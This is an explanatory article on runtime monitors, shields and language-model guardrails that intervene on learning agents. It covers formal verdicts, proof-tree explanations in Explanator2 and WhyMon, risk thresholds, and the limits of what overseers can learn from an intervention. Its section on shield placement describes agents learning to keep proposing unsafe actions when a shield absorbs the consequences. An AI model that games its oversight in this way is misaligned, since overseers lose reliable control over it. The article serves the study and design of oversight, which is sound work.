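# Runtime monitors and shields that explain why they intervened on an agent

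## What monitors, shields and their explanations are

A runtime monitor is a program that observes another system while it runs and checks whether it behaves as it should. A shield is a runtime monitor that also acts, by removing unsafe actions from the system's choices or replacing an unsafe action with a safe one. Engineers attach these programs to robots, cars, aircraft and software agents whose behaviour they cannot fully check beforehand, as is usually the case when the behaviour comes from machine learning. Often a person, called the overseer, sees the monitor's output and can accept, override or investigate it. Overseers tend to want to know why a monitor intervened. Researchers have begun to build monitors that give the reason, but whether the reason helps the overseer is a separate and harder question.

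Shields began as an addition to reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to their inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought them to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a system has to try an action to find out what it does, and some actions are too dangerous to try even once. Designers can subtract reward for unsafe actions, but this doesn't guarantee that even the trained system will avoid them, as the overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out.

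### A car, an obstacle and a brake

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate shielding with a vehicle at position 3 approaching an obstacle at position 7, four metres ahead. Suppose a learned driving agent proposes to keep its speed. The shield classifies this action as unsafe and sends "brake" to the controls instead.

The agent is the system that chooses actions, which in this example is the learned driver, and the environment is whatever it acts on. A state describes the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the car's position and the object's position, so the current state is (3, 7). An action is one of the options open to the agent in a state, such as keeping speed or braking. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions up to now. If the car was at position 1 a step ago, the trace is state (1, 7), keep speed,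 state (3, 7).

The specification is the rule, here that the car must never hit an object. Alshiekh and colleagues define a specification as a set of allowed traces. This definition covers simple limits and rules about order and timing, such as keeping a valve open for at least three seconds after it opens. Engineers usually write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold always, next or eventually. The collision rule is a safety specification, which states that something bad never happens. Any trace that violates a safety specification does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

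An intervention is any step a monitor takes that changes what happens, such as replacing "keep speed" with "brake", blocking an action, pausing the agent or handing control to a human driver.

### Four kinds of monitor

A rule checker needs the least, only a specification and a view of the trace. Bollig (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that it can work without a model of the system it watches. After each step it issues one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated or not yet decided. Under the collision rule, an accident-free drive of any length leaves the verdict undecided, because the car could still crash at the next step. A crash changes the verdict to violated, and Bollig proves that a definite verdict never changes afterwards. So a rule checker can guarantee that its definite verdicts are right, given what it observes. If it sees only part of what happens, a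 faulty run and a sound run may look identical to it, and in that case further observation won't distinguish them.

The other weakness is timing, because a program that checks for collisions reports one only once it has happened. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal occurs. An engineer could get an earlier warning by writing a stricter rule, such as a minimum distance, but the warning may still change nothing. The taxonomy in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a working-group report on runtime verification, calls a monitor's reaction passive when it leaves the running system more or less undisturbed and active when it affects the execution. An alarm on its own is passive, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, notes that an alarm prevents nothing unless some component has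 the authority to intervene.

A shield has that authority and also looks ahead, so it needs a world model as well as a rule. The world model is a simplified description of the environment that lists which states may follow each state and action, and usually how likely each one is. In the driving example, the model includes the distance the car covers per step at its present speed, which is two metres. Software uses the rule and the model to work out which actions are acceptable in each state. The shield can then give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can wait for the agent's choice and overwrite it if necessary, as in the example.

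A shield's guarantee depends on how its designers treat uncertainty. A shield with an absolute guarantee permits an action only if the agent can still avoid a violation afterwards, whatever the environment does. Where that is too strict to be usable, designers settle for a probabilistic guarantee. The shield then permits an action if the chance of a violation within a set number of steps is below a chosen risk threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their absolute shields interfere as little as possible, meaning that they forbid an action only if it could lead to a violation according to the model.

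A shield guarantees correct behaviour only if the environment behaves as its model assumes. It can ensure that the car never enters a state labelled "collision", but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. This limit is explicit in how Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield. They solve a game between the system and its environment, and the system automatically wins if the environment does something that the model rules out.

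Control engineers use close relatives of the shield, including safety filters and run time assurance systems. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a safety filter as continuously monitoring an autonomous system and adjusting its planned actions when necessary to prevent catastrophic failures. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which switches an aircraft from its main controller to a backup, as its running example. *Physical AI* adds that any such checker must fail for sufficiently different reasons than the system it checks. For example, a shield that takes its object positions from the same faulty camera as the driving agent will be wrong at the same moments.

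An anomaly detector uses training data instead of a rule. The data are typically records of normal operation, and the detector flags inputs or behaviour unlike them. If the driving agent learned on dry roads, a detector might raise an alarm in heavy snow even though nobody wrote a rule about snow. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish detectors of unfamiliar inputs from detectors of inputs on which the model is likely to fail in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The two sets of inputs only partly overlap, since a model may cope well with a strange scene and fail on an ordinary one. For that reason, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) warn in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a very good score at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

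Most such detectors are heuristics that correlate with faults and have no formal guarantee of correctness, according to *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). However, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) sets alarm thresholds from a small number of successful robot runs, which bounds the probability of a false alarm on further runs of the same sort. Because the method uses no examples of failure, it gives no bound on how many failures it misses.

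A guardrail checks the actions that a language-model agent proposes, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, before they run. (Usage varies: *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) uses "safety guardrails" for devices that are effectively shields.) A guardrail needs a policy text stating what the agent may do, because the action alone does not determine whether it is acceptable. *AdaGuard* (2026), a guardrail that accepts policies written by its users, illustrates this with two cases in which the request, action and result are identical and only the policy differs. The paper on *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, also describes a guardrail for such agents. A language model reads the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and then labels the action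 as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If the guardrail blocks the action, it gives the agent a short reason so that the agent can try something else.

How much a guardrail can guarantee depends on the rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that can send email and transfer money. One policy caps the total transferred to any recipient per day, which a guardrail can enforce exactly by keeping a count. Another policy forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Enforcing it requires judging whether a text contains personal information, and that judgment will sometimes be wrong, so the strongest possible guarantee is a statement about error rates. AdaGuard's four-billion-parameter version, for instance, judges correctly in 89.30% of cases on one test set and 71.82% on another. By contrast, *LEANGUARD* (2026) compiles policies into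 formal rules and admits an action only with a proof that the policy allows it. It is both a guardrail and a rule checker, so the four kinds are best taken as descriptions of what a monitor works from, and a single product may combine several.

### What an explanation can answer

People rarely ask for the causes of an event as such. Research in philosophy and cognitive science, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews, finds that they ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the other thing unspoken. The overseer of the car asks why it braked rather than kept its speed. A passenger who had expected a lane change has a different question and needs a different answer. For an intervention, the useful questions come down to four, with these answers in the driving example:

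1. Which rule fired? The car must not hit an object.
2. On what evidence? The car is at position 3 and the object at position 7. That is less than five metres, the distance below which only braking counts as safe.
3. What would have happened otherwise? At unchanged speed the car would have reached position 5, and from there even braking would have ended in a collision within two steps.
4. Which actions remained allowed? Braking, and nothing else.

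A shield contains the information needed to answer all four questions, because its designers needed the same rule and world model to build it. A rule checker can name the rule and the events that broke it, but without a world model it can't work out what would have happened otherwise. An anomaly detector has no rule to cite, and its evidence is a score for how unfamiliar an input is, which means little to a driver. A guardrail that runs on a language model can give fluent answers to every question whether or not they are faithful, meaning that they state what actually produced the verdict.

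Even a faithful explanation, such as the third answer above, describes what happens in the world model, which may differ from what would have happened on the road. If the object at position 7 were a plastic bag that the camera software had labelled as solid, the explanation would accurately report the shield's reasons, but the braking would have been unnecessary.

The four answers also don't explain the agent's own choice. The driving agent may have tried to keep its speed because it failed to register the object, or because it had learned that slowing down reduces its reward. The shield's explanation is the same in both cases. A separate field, explainable reinforcement learning, studies why agents choose their actions, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews over 250 of its papers. Rieder and colleagues place their work outside that field because they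 explain why certain actions are dangerous, not what the agent intended. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) criticizes runtime monitors for detecting a violated constraint without explaining how the system came to approach it. The criticism is fair if the goal is to repair the agent, but an overseer who has only seconds to decide whether to override the brake mostly needs the monitor's reasons.

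### What the overseer faces

Four cases can arise. In a true alarm, the monitor intervenes when there is a real hazard, such as a concrete block on the road. In a false alarm, it intervenes over the plastic bag. In a miss, the camera fails to detect a concrete block and the monitor does not intervene. In correct silence, the road is empty and the monitor does not intervene, which will be by far the most common case on most drives.

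Ray defines the two kinds of error exactly. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the action is acceptable, and the miss rate is the probability of no alarm when it is not. A designer can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise. Ray shows that, for a single decision on fixed information, there is a best achievable trade-off between the two. Improving on it requires better information, such as readings from a second sensor.

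These cases can be hard for an overseer to tell apart. After a shield brakes a car, a true alarm and a false alarm look much the same, because either way the car has slowed down and hit nothing. If the alarm was true, the shield prevented the collision that would have proved it. When the monitor misses a danger, the overseer usually has no explanation to read, because most explanations come with an intervention.

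People who build explained monitors therefore hope that explanations will help overseers in two ways. The first is by improving their decisions when an alarm sounds. An overseer who learns that the car braked for an object four metres ahead can check the road and release the brake if the object is a bag, or leave it on if it is a block. The second is by teaching overseers the monitor's limits, which is the only way explanations could help with misses. After fifty explanations that all concern distances to detected objects, an overseer might conclude that the shield does not protect against objects the camera fails to detect, and watch more closely at night. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) expresses the general expectation that explanations let people understand a machine better and so monitor it better.

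The same fifty explanations could also do harm. Each is clear and correct, so the overseer may feel that the shield protects against all the hazards on the road. This is false reassurance, a rise in the overseer's confidence without a matching rise in failures caught. Research on alarms distinguishes compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on without checking when it is silent), and false reassurance could distort either.

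Researchers who work on shields mostly state their aim as trust. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* closes by asking whether researchers can explain shields in ways that increase trust. Rieder and colleagues present their method as enhancing trust, but they measure the size of the explanation and leave a user study to future work. Trust is an awkward target for an overseer's tool because it may rise either when the overseer understands when the shield works or when the overseer stops paying attention. A questionnaire about trust could give the same score in both cases.

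## Checking a rule at runtime and explaining the verdict

For some sensible-sounding rules, a monitor never reaches a verdict that it could explain. A rule in temporal logic describes a whole run of a system, which may go on forever, but a monitor has only the trace so far.

### Rules that no monitor can decide

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the standard definition of the three verdicts, which depend on all the infinite ways the trace so far could continue. The verdict is "satisfied" if the rule holds on every continuation, "violated" if it fails on every continuation, and "not yet decided" if it holds on some and fails on others.

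Now take the rule that every request eventually gets an answer. In temporal logic it reads:

always (request → eventually answer)

The arrow means "if … then". After any finite trace, the rule can still fail or hold. It fails if the system receives only requests from then on. It holds if the system produces only answers from then on, because an answer then follows every earlier request. A monitor can therefore never reach a verdict, and Amjad and colleagues conclude that no runtime monitor can be useful for this rule.

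A monitor can decide other rules on only some traces. For example, a rule may require that either *b* holds at the second step or *a* holds infinitely often. If *b* holds at the second step, the monitor can report "satisfied" immediately. If it doesn't, no later observation can settle whether the rule holds. Bollig calls such a trace "ugly", as opposed to good (the rule is certain to hold) or bad (the rule is certain to fail). An overseer who sees "not yet decided" can't tell from that verdict whether later observations could still settle the question.

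A rule is monitorable if a definite verdict remains reachable from every trace. Bollig proves that an algorithm can determine whether a given rule is monitorable, so designers can check this beforehand. All safety rules are monitorable, as are rules that a finite trace can confirm, such as "the car eventually arrives", and some mixtures of the two.

Turning a monitorable rule into a monitor is mechanical. One method, formula progression, rewrites the rule after each step into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For example, "never collide" stays the same until a collision turns it into "false", and "eventually arrive" stays the same until arrival turns it into "true". The monitor issues a verdict once the remaining rule is bound to be true or bound to be false. Amjad and colleagues prove that this method gives the right verdicts as long as the software recognizes every formula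 that is bound to be true or false. Recognizing all of them can take a lot of computation, so some monitors use faster checks that miss a few. Bollig's method compiles the rule in advance into a machine with finitely many states, each labelled with a verdict, so the monitor only has to move from state to state as events arrive.

Three-valued verdicts can be hard to explain part by part, because a rule can be satisfied while its parts are still undecided. For example, "eventually a, or eventually not a" is certain to hold before anything has happened, because the first state must either contain a or lack it, but neither half is certain by itself. The explaining monitors described below avoid this problem by accepting only rules whose requirements about the future have a deadline, and by delaying each verdict until the monitor has observed enough of the trace to evaluate every part.

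### Adding a time limit

Most people who write "eventually" in a rule have some deadline in mind anyway. Metric temporal logic lets them state it. Every event in the trace has a time-stamp, and each temporal operator can have an interval that limits how far ahead or back it reaches. "Every request gets an answer within five seconds" becomes:

always (request → eventually[0,5] answer)

"Every" becomes "always", the link between request and answer becomes an if-then, and "within five seconds" becomes the interval from 0 to 5. These changes make the rule decidable. If a request arrives at second 10 and the clock passes second 15 without an answer, the rule has failed, and a later answer can't change that.

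The monitor still has to detect that the clock has passed second 15. Many monitors update only when an event arrives, so if the next event after the request comes at second 100, they report the missed deadline 85 seconds late. Bollig discusses a similar case and concludes that a monitor for timed rules may need timeouts so that it can react when time passes without an event.

Metric temporal logic can also describe the past. The formula "a since b" holds now if b held at some moment in the past and a has held at every moment after it, up to and including the present. For example, if a is "the door is locked" and b is "a guard checks the door", the formula holds when the door has stayed locked since a guard checked it. Adding the interval [1,2] requires that check to have happened between one and two time units ago.

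### A proof as the verdict

A conventional monitor for such rules outputs only true or false at each point of the trace. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, 2023) presents Explanator2, a monitor that instead outputs a proof in the form of a tree. The root is the verdict on the whole rule, the nodes below it are the verdicts on the parts that justify it, and the leaves are facts from the trace, such as "b is missing at point 3".

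Each step in the tree must follow one of a fixed list of proof rules. To prove that "b and c" holds, the monitor has to prove both parts. To prove that it fails, one missing part is enough. "Since" has more ways to fail. For "a since b" with a time window, there are three:

1. The trace is too young, so the window lies before the first event.
2. b fails at every point in the window.
3. a fails at some point, and b fails from that point until the end of the window. Any earlier b no longer counts, because the gap in a comes after it.

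Lima and colleagues prove that their list of proof rules is sound and complete, meaning that a proof of violation exists exactly when the monitored rule fails. They also kept the proof rules close to the meaning of the temporal operators. Some earlier systems unfold these operators one step at a time, which Lima and colleagues believe is harder to follow because users don't think of the operators that way.

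Their running example uses the formula "a since[1,2] (b and c)" on a trace of six events:

| Point | Time-stamp | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | a, b, c |
| 1 | 3 | a, b |
| 2 | 3 | a, b |
| 3 | 3 | nothing |
| 4 | 3 | a |
| 5 | 4 | a |

At point 0 the formula fails because nothing happened one or two time units earlier. At point 1 it holds because b and c occurred together at point 0, two time units ago, and a has held since. The same is true at point 2. At point 3 the formula fails because a is missing, and the proof needs only that one fact. The formula also fails at point 4 because a was missing at point 3.

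Point 5 is more complicated. Its time-stamp is 4, so the window now covers time-stamps 2 and 3, which means points 1 to 4. Point 0, the only moment when b and c occurred together, has dropped out. A proof of violation has to show that none of the four remaining points will do, and Lima and colleagues give three valid ones:

- **The b proof.** a is missing at point 3, which rules out points 1 and 2. b is missing at point 3 and at point 4, so "b and c" fails at both.
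- **The c proof.** It is identical, except that c is the missing fact at points 3 and 4.
- **The whole-window proof.** c is missing at points 1, 2, 3 and 4, so "b and c" fails throughout the window. The gap in a plays no part.

The size of a proof is its number of steps. The b proof has six: one for "since", one for the missing a, and two for each of the two failures of "b and c" (one for the "and" and one for the missing fact). The c proof also has six. The whole-window proof has nine: one for "since" and two for each of four points.

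### The shortest proof may leave out the fault

Explanator2 always outputs a proof of the smallest possible size, on the grounds that small proofs tend to be easier to understand. In this example it outputs the b proof. The c proof is just as short, and so is a proof that uses b at point 3 and c at point 4, or the reverse. Nothing in the trace favours one of these four, so which one the user sees depends on how the program breaks ties.

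The choice of proof matters a great deal to someone who has to repair something. Suppose that a, b and c are signals from three sensors. An engineer who reads the b proof will check sensors a and b, but restoring b at points 3 and 4 would not have helped, because c was missing there too. The formula needs b and c together somewhere in the window, and c is absent from all of it, so no repair can work without c. Sensor c sent no signal after the first event, which an engineer would probably call the fault, but c does not appear in the b proof. The whole-window proof shows that c was missing throughout, but Explanator2 rejects it because it is three steps longer.

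The b proof is still correct. Its facts are a sufficient reason for the violation because they guarantee it whatever else happened on the trace. But the engineer wants the smallest change that would have produced the opposite verdict. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) define both kinds of explanation for rules without time limits and call the second kind contrastive. They prove that contrastive explanations are the same as the causes identified by a recent formal definition of causation over time.

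Applied to the six-event trace, the contrastive idea gives four smallest repairs:

- c at point 1 and a at point 3
- c at point 2 and a at point 3
- b and c at point 3
- b and c at point 4

Signal c appears in all four alternatives, so an overseer who saw this list would have good reason to check sensor c first. However, the overseer would have more to read than with a single proof.

Minimal proofs work better when only one thing has gone wrong. Another of Lima and colleagues' examples is a rule that requires a particular event to occur at least every three time units between a start event and an end event. On their trace, the start comes at time 56 and the end at 61, with nothing in between. The proof consists of the start at 56, the end at 61, and the absence of any qualifying event from 58 to 61. An engineer would explain the violation in much the same way. When several things fail together,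 however, the monitor can prove the violation from some of the failures and omit the rest.

### Checking the proof

A proof also lets a second program check the monitor's work. Explanator2's algorithm is about 4,000 lines of ordinary code, which could contain mistakes, so Lima and colleagues wrote a separate checker. It takes the trace, the formula and the proof, and checks that every step follows the proof rules. They proved the checker correct using the proof assistant Isabelle, which verifies mathematical arguments line by line. The definitions and proofs run to 19,000 lines. Users who turn the checker on don't have to trust the monitor's algorithm, but the monitor then runs more slowly.

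They still have to trust the trace and the formula. If a faulty logger failed to record b at point 3, the checker will approve a proof that contains the logger's error. It will also approve a proof for a badly written rule.

The checker also accepts the b proof, the c proof and the whole-window proof, because all three are valid. A second verified program tests whether a proof is as short as possible by computing a shortest proof of its own and comparing only their sizes, so the two proofs may cite different facts. Formal verification can thus establish that an explanation is true and that no shorter one exists, but not that it contains the fact the overseer needs.

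### Events that carry data

The letters in the example above carry no data, but real rules often concern particular people, files or accounts, and have to express that the same file appears in two events. Metric first-order temporal logic adds variables for this purpose, along with "for all" and "there exists". *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, 2024) extends proof-tree verdicts to this language in a tool called WhyMon.

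One example used to illustrate WhyMon is a company rule that an author may publish a file only if the author's manager approved it within the previous seven days. On day 10, an employee named Charlie publishes files 152 and 163. Both publications break the rule, but for different reasons, so WhyMon produces a separate proof for each. File 152 was approved only on day 0, which is too early. Merlin approved file 163 on day 4, but stopped being Charlie's manager that same day. A monitor that only listed violations would output "Charlie, 152" and "Charlie, 163" and leave the user to work out the reasons.

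The proof for file 152 has to show that no manager approved it. There are infinitely many possible manager names, so the proof can't go through them one at a time. Names that appear in neither the trace nor the rule are interchangeable, so WhyMon covers them all with a single proof. It gives each relevant name that does appear its own proof, then merges identical proofs. The result is finite, and another checker verified in Isabelle can certify it.

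*SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion-detection systems reason about time, found only one temporal-reasoning tool, WhyMon, that records a derivation an outside program can check. WhyMon's predecessor, Explanator2, arguably qualifies too. The survey also found no use of such certified explanations in intrusion analysis.

*WHYMON* (2024), by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, describes a case study in which WhyMon's developers applied it to account takeovers, where an attacker logs in with somebody else's password. Websites usually detect takeovers with a statistical risk score, and it can take an analyst a long time to determine whether the score for a particular login was correct. The case study supplements the score with a rule that flags a login if the same user logged in from a different country within about the previous two and a half minutes, with no other login in between.

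The data come from a synthetic set of 31.3 million login attempts, modelled on the records of a Norwegian telecommunications company. The developers took 150 time-points around an attempt that the company's security team had labelled a takeover. WhyMon flagged that attempt, and its explanation shows that user 5 logged in from Norway and made no other attempts before logging in from Romania less than 2.6 minutes later. An analyst could check each of these facts against the log, which is hardly possible with a risk score.

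The case study is modest evidence. The developers chose a segment in which they knew an attack had occurred, and they report neither a false-alarm rate nor a comparison with analysts who had no explanation. The rule also flagged many changes of country by user 2, who accounted for roughly 45% of all entries in the dataset. The developers suspect a data error or an administrator's account. If so, these were false alarms, even though each came with a valid proof that the rule's conditions were met. Reading the explanations did help the developers discover the odd account and a mistake in an early version of their rule.

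WhyMon is also slow. On the takeover rule, it needed 48 minutes to process 51 minutes of the login trace, so it barely kept pace with the events. Its graphical interface performs poorly with complex rules on traces of more than 500 time-points. A second test checked about five million time-points from a data-collection project at Nokia against the rule that data deleted from one database must disappear from another within a minute. WhyMon took 17 minutes and 51 seconds. MonPoly, a monitor that lists violations without explaining them, took 1 minute and 10 seconds on an equivalent rule. Lima and colleagues suggest using a fast monitor to search the whole trace and WhyMon to explain the short stretches where something went wrong. That would suit an investigator reading the log afterwards. It might also be quick enough for an overseer who must respond at once, depending on the rule and on how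 much of the trace the explanation needs.

### Causes in continuous signals

For continuous signals, such as the speed of a car or aircraft, it matters how badly a rule fails as well as whether it fails. Signal temporal logic replaces the letters in a formula with comparisons such as "speed < 10". A monitor can then compute by how much the rule holds or fails, as a margin that is positive when it holds and negative when it fails.

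*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) shows how the standard runtime monitor can leave an overseer uninformed after a rule is first broken. In its first example, a vehicle must stay below speed 10 for 100 time units, and the monitor reports the best margin that any future behavior could still achieve. The vehicle passes the limit at time 20, and by time 30 the margin has fallen to −5. The vehicle then slows down, is back under the limit at time 35, and breaks it again between 40 and 45, but the reading stays at −5. The reading is correct because nothing that happens later can undo the worst moment. This permanence makes definite verdicts dependable, but it also means the overseer can't tell from the reading that the first violation has ended or that a second has begun.

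Zhang and colleagues' alternative is to report, at each instant, whether that instant contributes to a violation. Their second example has the same form as the request rule:

always[0,100] (speed > 10 → eventually[0,5] acceleration < 0)

The rule requires the car to start slowing down within five time units whenever it goes faster than 10. The car passes speed 10 at time 20 and keeps accelerating, so it violates the rule at time 25. At time 30, the monitor's set of causes consists of the excessive speed from time 20 to 25 and the lack of braking from time 20 to 30. After that, the car brakes, the set stops growing, and the monitor marks the new instants as irrelevant to the violation.

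A second version of the monitor adds a number for how far the current instant is from being a cause. At time 30 the number is −3, which means the instant is a cause, and at time 35 it is +5, which means the instant is not close to being one. The standard monitor's reading is still available, because it equals the lowest number so far. Zhang and colleagues report that the extra detail adds little to the running time. An overseer should be careful with the number, though, because in this example the calculation compares a margin in speed directly with a margin in acceleration, so the result has no obvious physical unit.

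When an "and" fails, Zhang and colleagues' method collects every part that failed, whereas Explanator2's minimal proof picks only one. At point 3 of the six-event trace, Zhang and colleagues' method would list both b and c, so the explanation could not omit the silent sensor.

The drawback is a longer and less selective list. The causes in the braking example include ten time units without braking, although braking at time 25 alone would have satisfied the rule for every moment of speeding from 20 to 25. The list also covers only the signals, so it can't show whether the car failed to brake because of a worn part or a bad decision by the driving agent. For computer intrusions, *SoK* similarly distinguishes linking an alert to events and rules from finding the root cause, which requires a causal model of the system.

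### Whether anyone has tested these explanations on users

Work on these methods has continued. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber on the computational complexity of causation over time. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies three-valued verdicts where the overseers would be people with demanding jobs. Its monitor checks spoken exchanges against operational procedures and links each violation to the observed facts behind it. The paper counts a verdict as explainable because it has this link, regardless of how well a controller understands it.

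The other evaluations are similar. Fionda and colleagues ran their method on real-world event logs. The two WhyMon papers include no user study, and their evidence consists of worked examples, case studies by the developers and running times. Shorter proofs are plausibly easier to understand, but the six-event trace suggests that an easily understood proof can still lead the reader to the wrong sensor. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving some engineers the b proof and others the whole-window proof, then counting how many in each group find the sensor that went silent.

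## Computing a shield and setting its risk threshold

A shield checks an action before the agent takes it, so its designers must work out what each action could lead to and decide how much risk to accept. Both steps affect what an overseer can later learn from a blocked action.

### From a rule to a set of permitted actions

The designers start with a safety specification, which software compiles into a finite-state machine, much as in Bollig's method for rule checkers. They also need a world model, usually a Markov decision process, which has three parts:

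- the states, including a starting state
- the actions available in each state
- for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state

In the model, the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Software combines this model with the rule's machine, so that breaking the rule means reaching an unsafe state. The model can omit whatever doesn't affect safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone, where designers can leave out the temperature and the destination.

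To guarantee safety absolutely, designers ignore the probabilities and treat the environment as an opponent that can pick any possible next state. Software marks the unsafe states, then repeatedly marks every state from which the opponent can force the agent into a marked one, until no more states qualify. The agent can stay safe forever from any unmarked state, and the shield permits exactly the actions certain to lead to another unmarked state.

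Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank that must neither reach 100 litres nor run dry. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the full rate with no outflow would fill the tank. An overseer who saw only the current level would have trouble guessing this reason, because 94 litres is still within the limit.

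Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield meets two requirements, correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that every trace the agent, shield and environment can produce together obeys the rule, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. To prove minimal interference, they construct an environment for every action the shield forbids. The environment fits both the model and the trace so far, and in it the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. That violation may be very unlikely, so a shield can meet this requirement and still block many actions that would have turned out fine.

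### Computing the risk of an action

Absolute safety is often unattainable. A drone, for example, can't rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically. The designers then keep the probabilities and limit the calculation to a number of steps, *h*, such as the length of a mission. Without a limit, even a very small risk per step would add up to near certainty. The risk of action *a* in state *s* is:

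risk(*s*, *a*, *h*) = sum over next states *s′* of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × lowest risk(*s′*, *h* − 1)

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, and the lowest risk of a state is the risk of its safest action. An unsafe state has risk 1, and a safe state with no steps left has risk 0. Software starts from these values and works up to *h* steps, in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

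Suppose that a car can keep its speed or brake. Either action leads to one of two states, whose lowest risks are 0.01 and 0.6:

| Action | Chance of the 0.01 state | Chance of the 0.6 state | Risk of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069 |
| Brake | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.0218 |

With a risk threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks "keep speed". With a threshold of 0.075, it blocks neither action, although the road, the car and the model are the same. The label "unsafe" therefore depends partly on the threshold someone chose when setting up the shield. To tell how close the decision was, an overseer needs to see both the risk of "keep speed", 0.069, and the threshold, 0.05.

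*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates how the risk threshold affects a whole route. A drone delivers a package across a grid, and in each cell wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. Shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps let the drone fly between two buildings, while a threshold of zero forces it to go around them. Agents with the two looser shields also learned faster and earned more reward than agents with the strict shield or no shield.

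The designer also chooses how many steps ahead the shield looks. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) warn in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that looking too few steps ahead can let the agent into a situation where every action is dangerous.

Some shields use a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) sets the strictness of this comparison with a parameter δ between 0 and 1. The shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, which here is braking. With δ = 0.5, the limit is twice the risk of braking, or 0.0436, so the shield blocks "keep speed". With δ = 0.3, the limit rises to about 0.073, so the shield permits "keep speed".

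A relative threshold always leaves at least one action, but it can be lax in dangerous situations and strict in harmless ones. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, a δ of 0.5 permits actions with a risk of up to 0.8. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any. The explanation should match the type of threshold, because "more than twice as risky as braking" is a reason based on a relative threshold and "above 5%" is one based on an absolute threshold.

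### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it lists the permitted actions in advance and post-posed if it overwrites the agent's choice. A preemptive shield leaves the final decision to the agent, but the agent's software must be able to use the list. A post-posed shield works even with a finished agent that has no information about the shield.

Designers can convert a preemptive shield into a post-posed one and vice versa, so the placement need not change which actions count as safe, but it does change what the log contains. After a post-posed shield intervenes, the log shows both the agent's choice, "keep speed", and the shield's replacement, "brake", so an overseer can ask why the car braked instead of keeping its speed. A preemptive shield removes "keep speed" from the list before the agent chooses, so the log doesn't show whether the agent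 would have chosen it.

Placement also affects learning. When a post-posed shield replaces an action during training, designers can punish the agent for its proposal or give it the reward the replacement earned. The second option may teach the agent to keep proposing unsafe actions, since they never have bad consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that, with either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

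Könighofer and colleagues found support for this in experiments with a two-player version of the game Snake. Shielded agents performed better during training, but in most experiments their final behaviour was less safe than that of agents trained without a shield, even when the shield penalized blocked actions. An overseer who turns off a shield because of its false alarms may therefore have an agent that never learned to avoid unsafe actions.

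### What a threshold guarantees over a whole run

A shield that applies a risk threshold of 0.05 at each step can allow a much higher risk over a whole run. Suppose that at every step the agent can take a shortcut with a 4% chance of a crash, and that it could drive without any risk afterwards. The shield permits the shortcut because the total risk, 0.04, is below the threshold. It makes the same calculation at every step, so an agent that takes the shortcut 20 times has a 56% chance of crashing.

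The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but nothing makes it do so. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this problem. A shield could instead count the risks the agent has already taken, but the paper avoids this because such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They also restrict the agent because of dangers it has already survived.

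*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can keep the risk of a whole run below the limit without restricting agents that already respect it.

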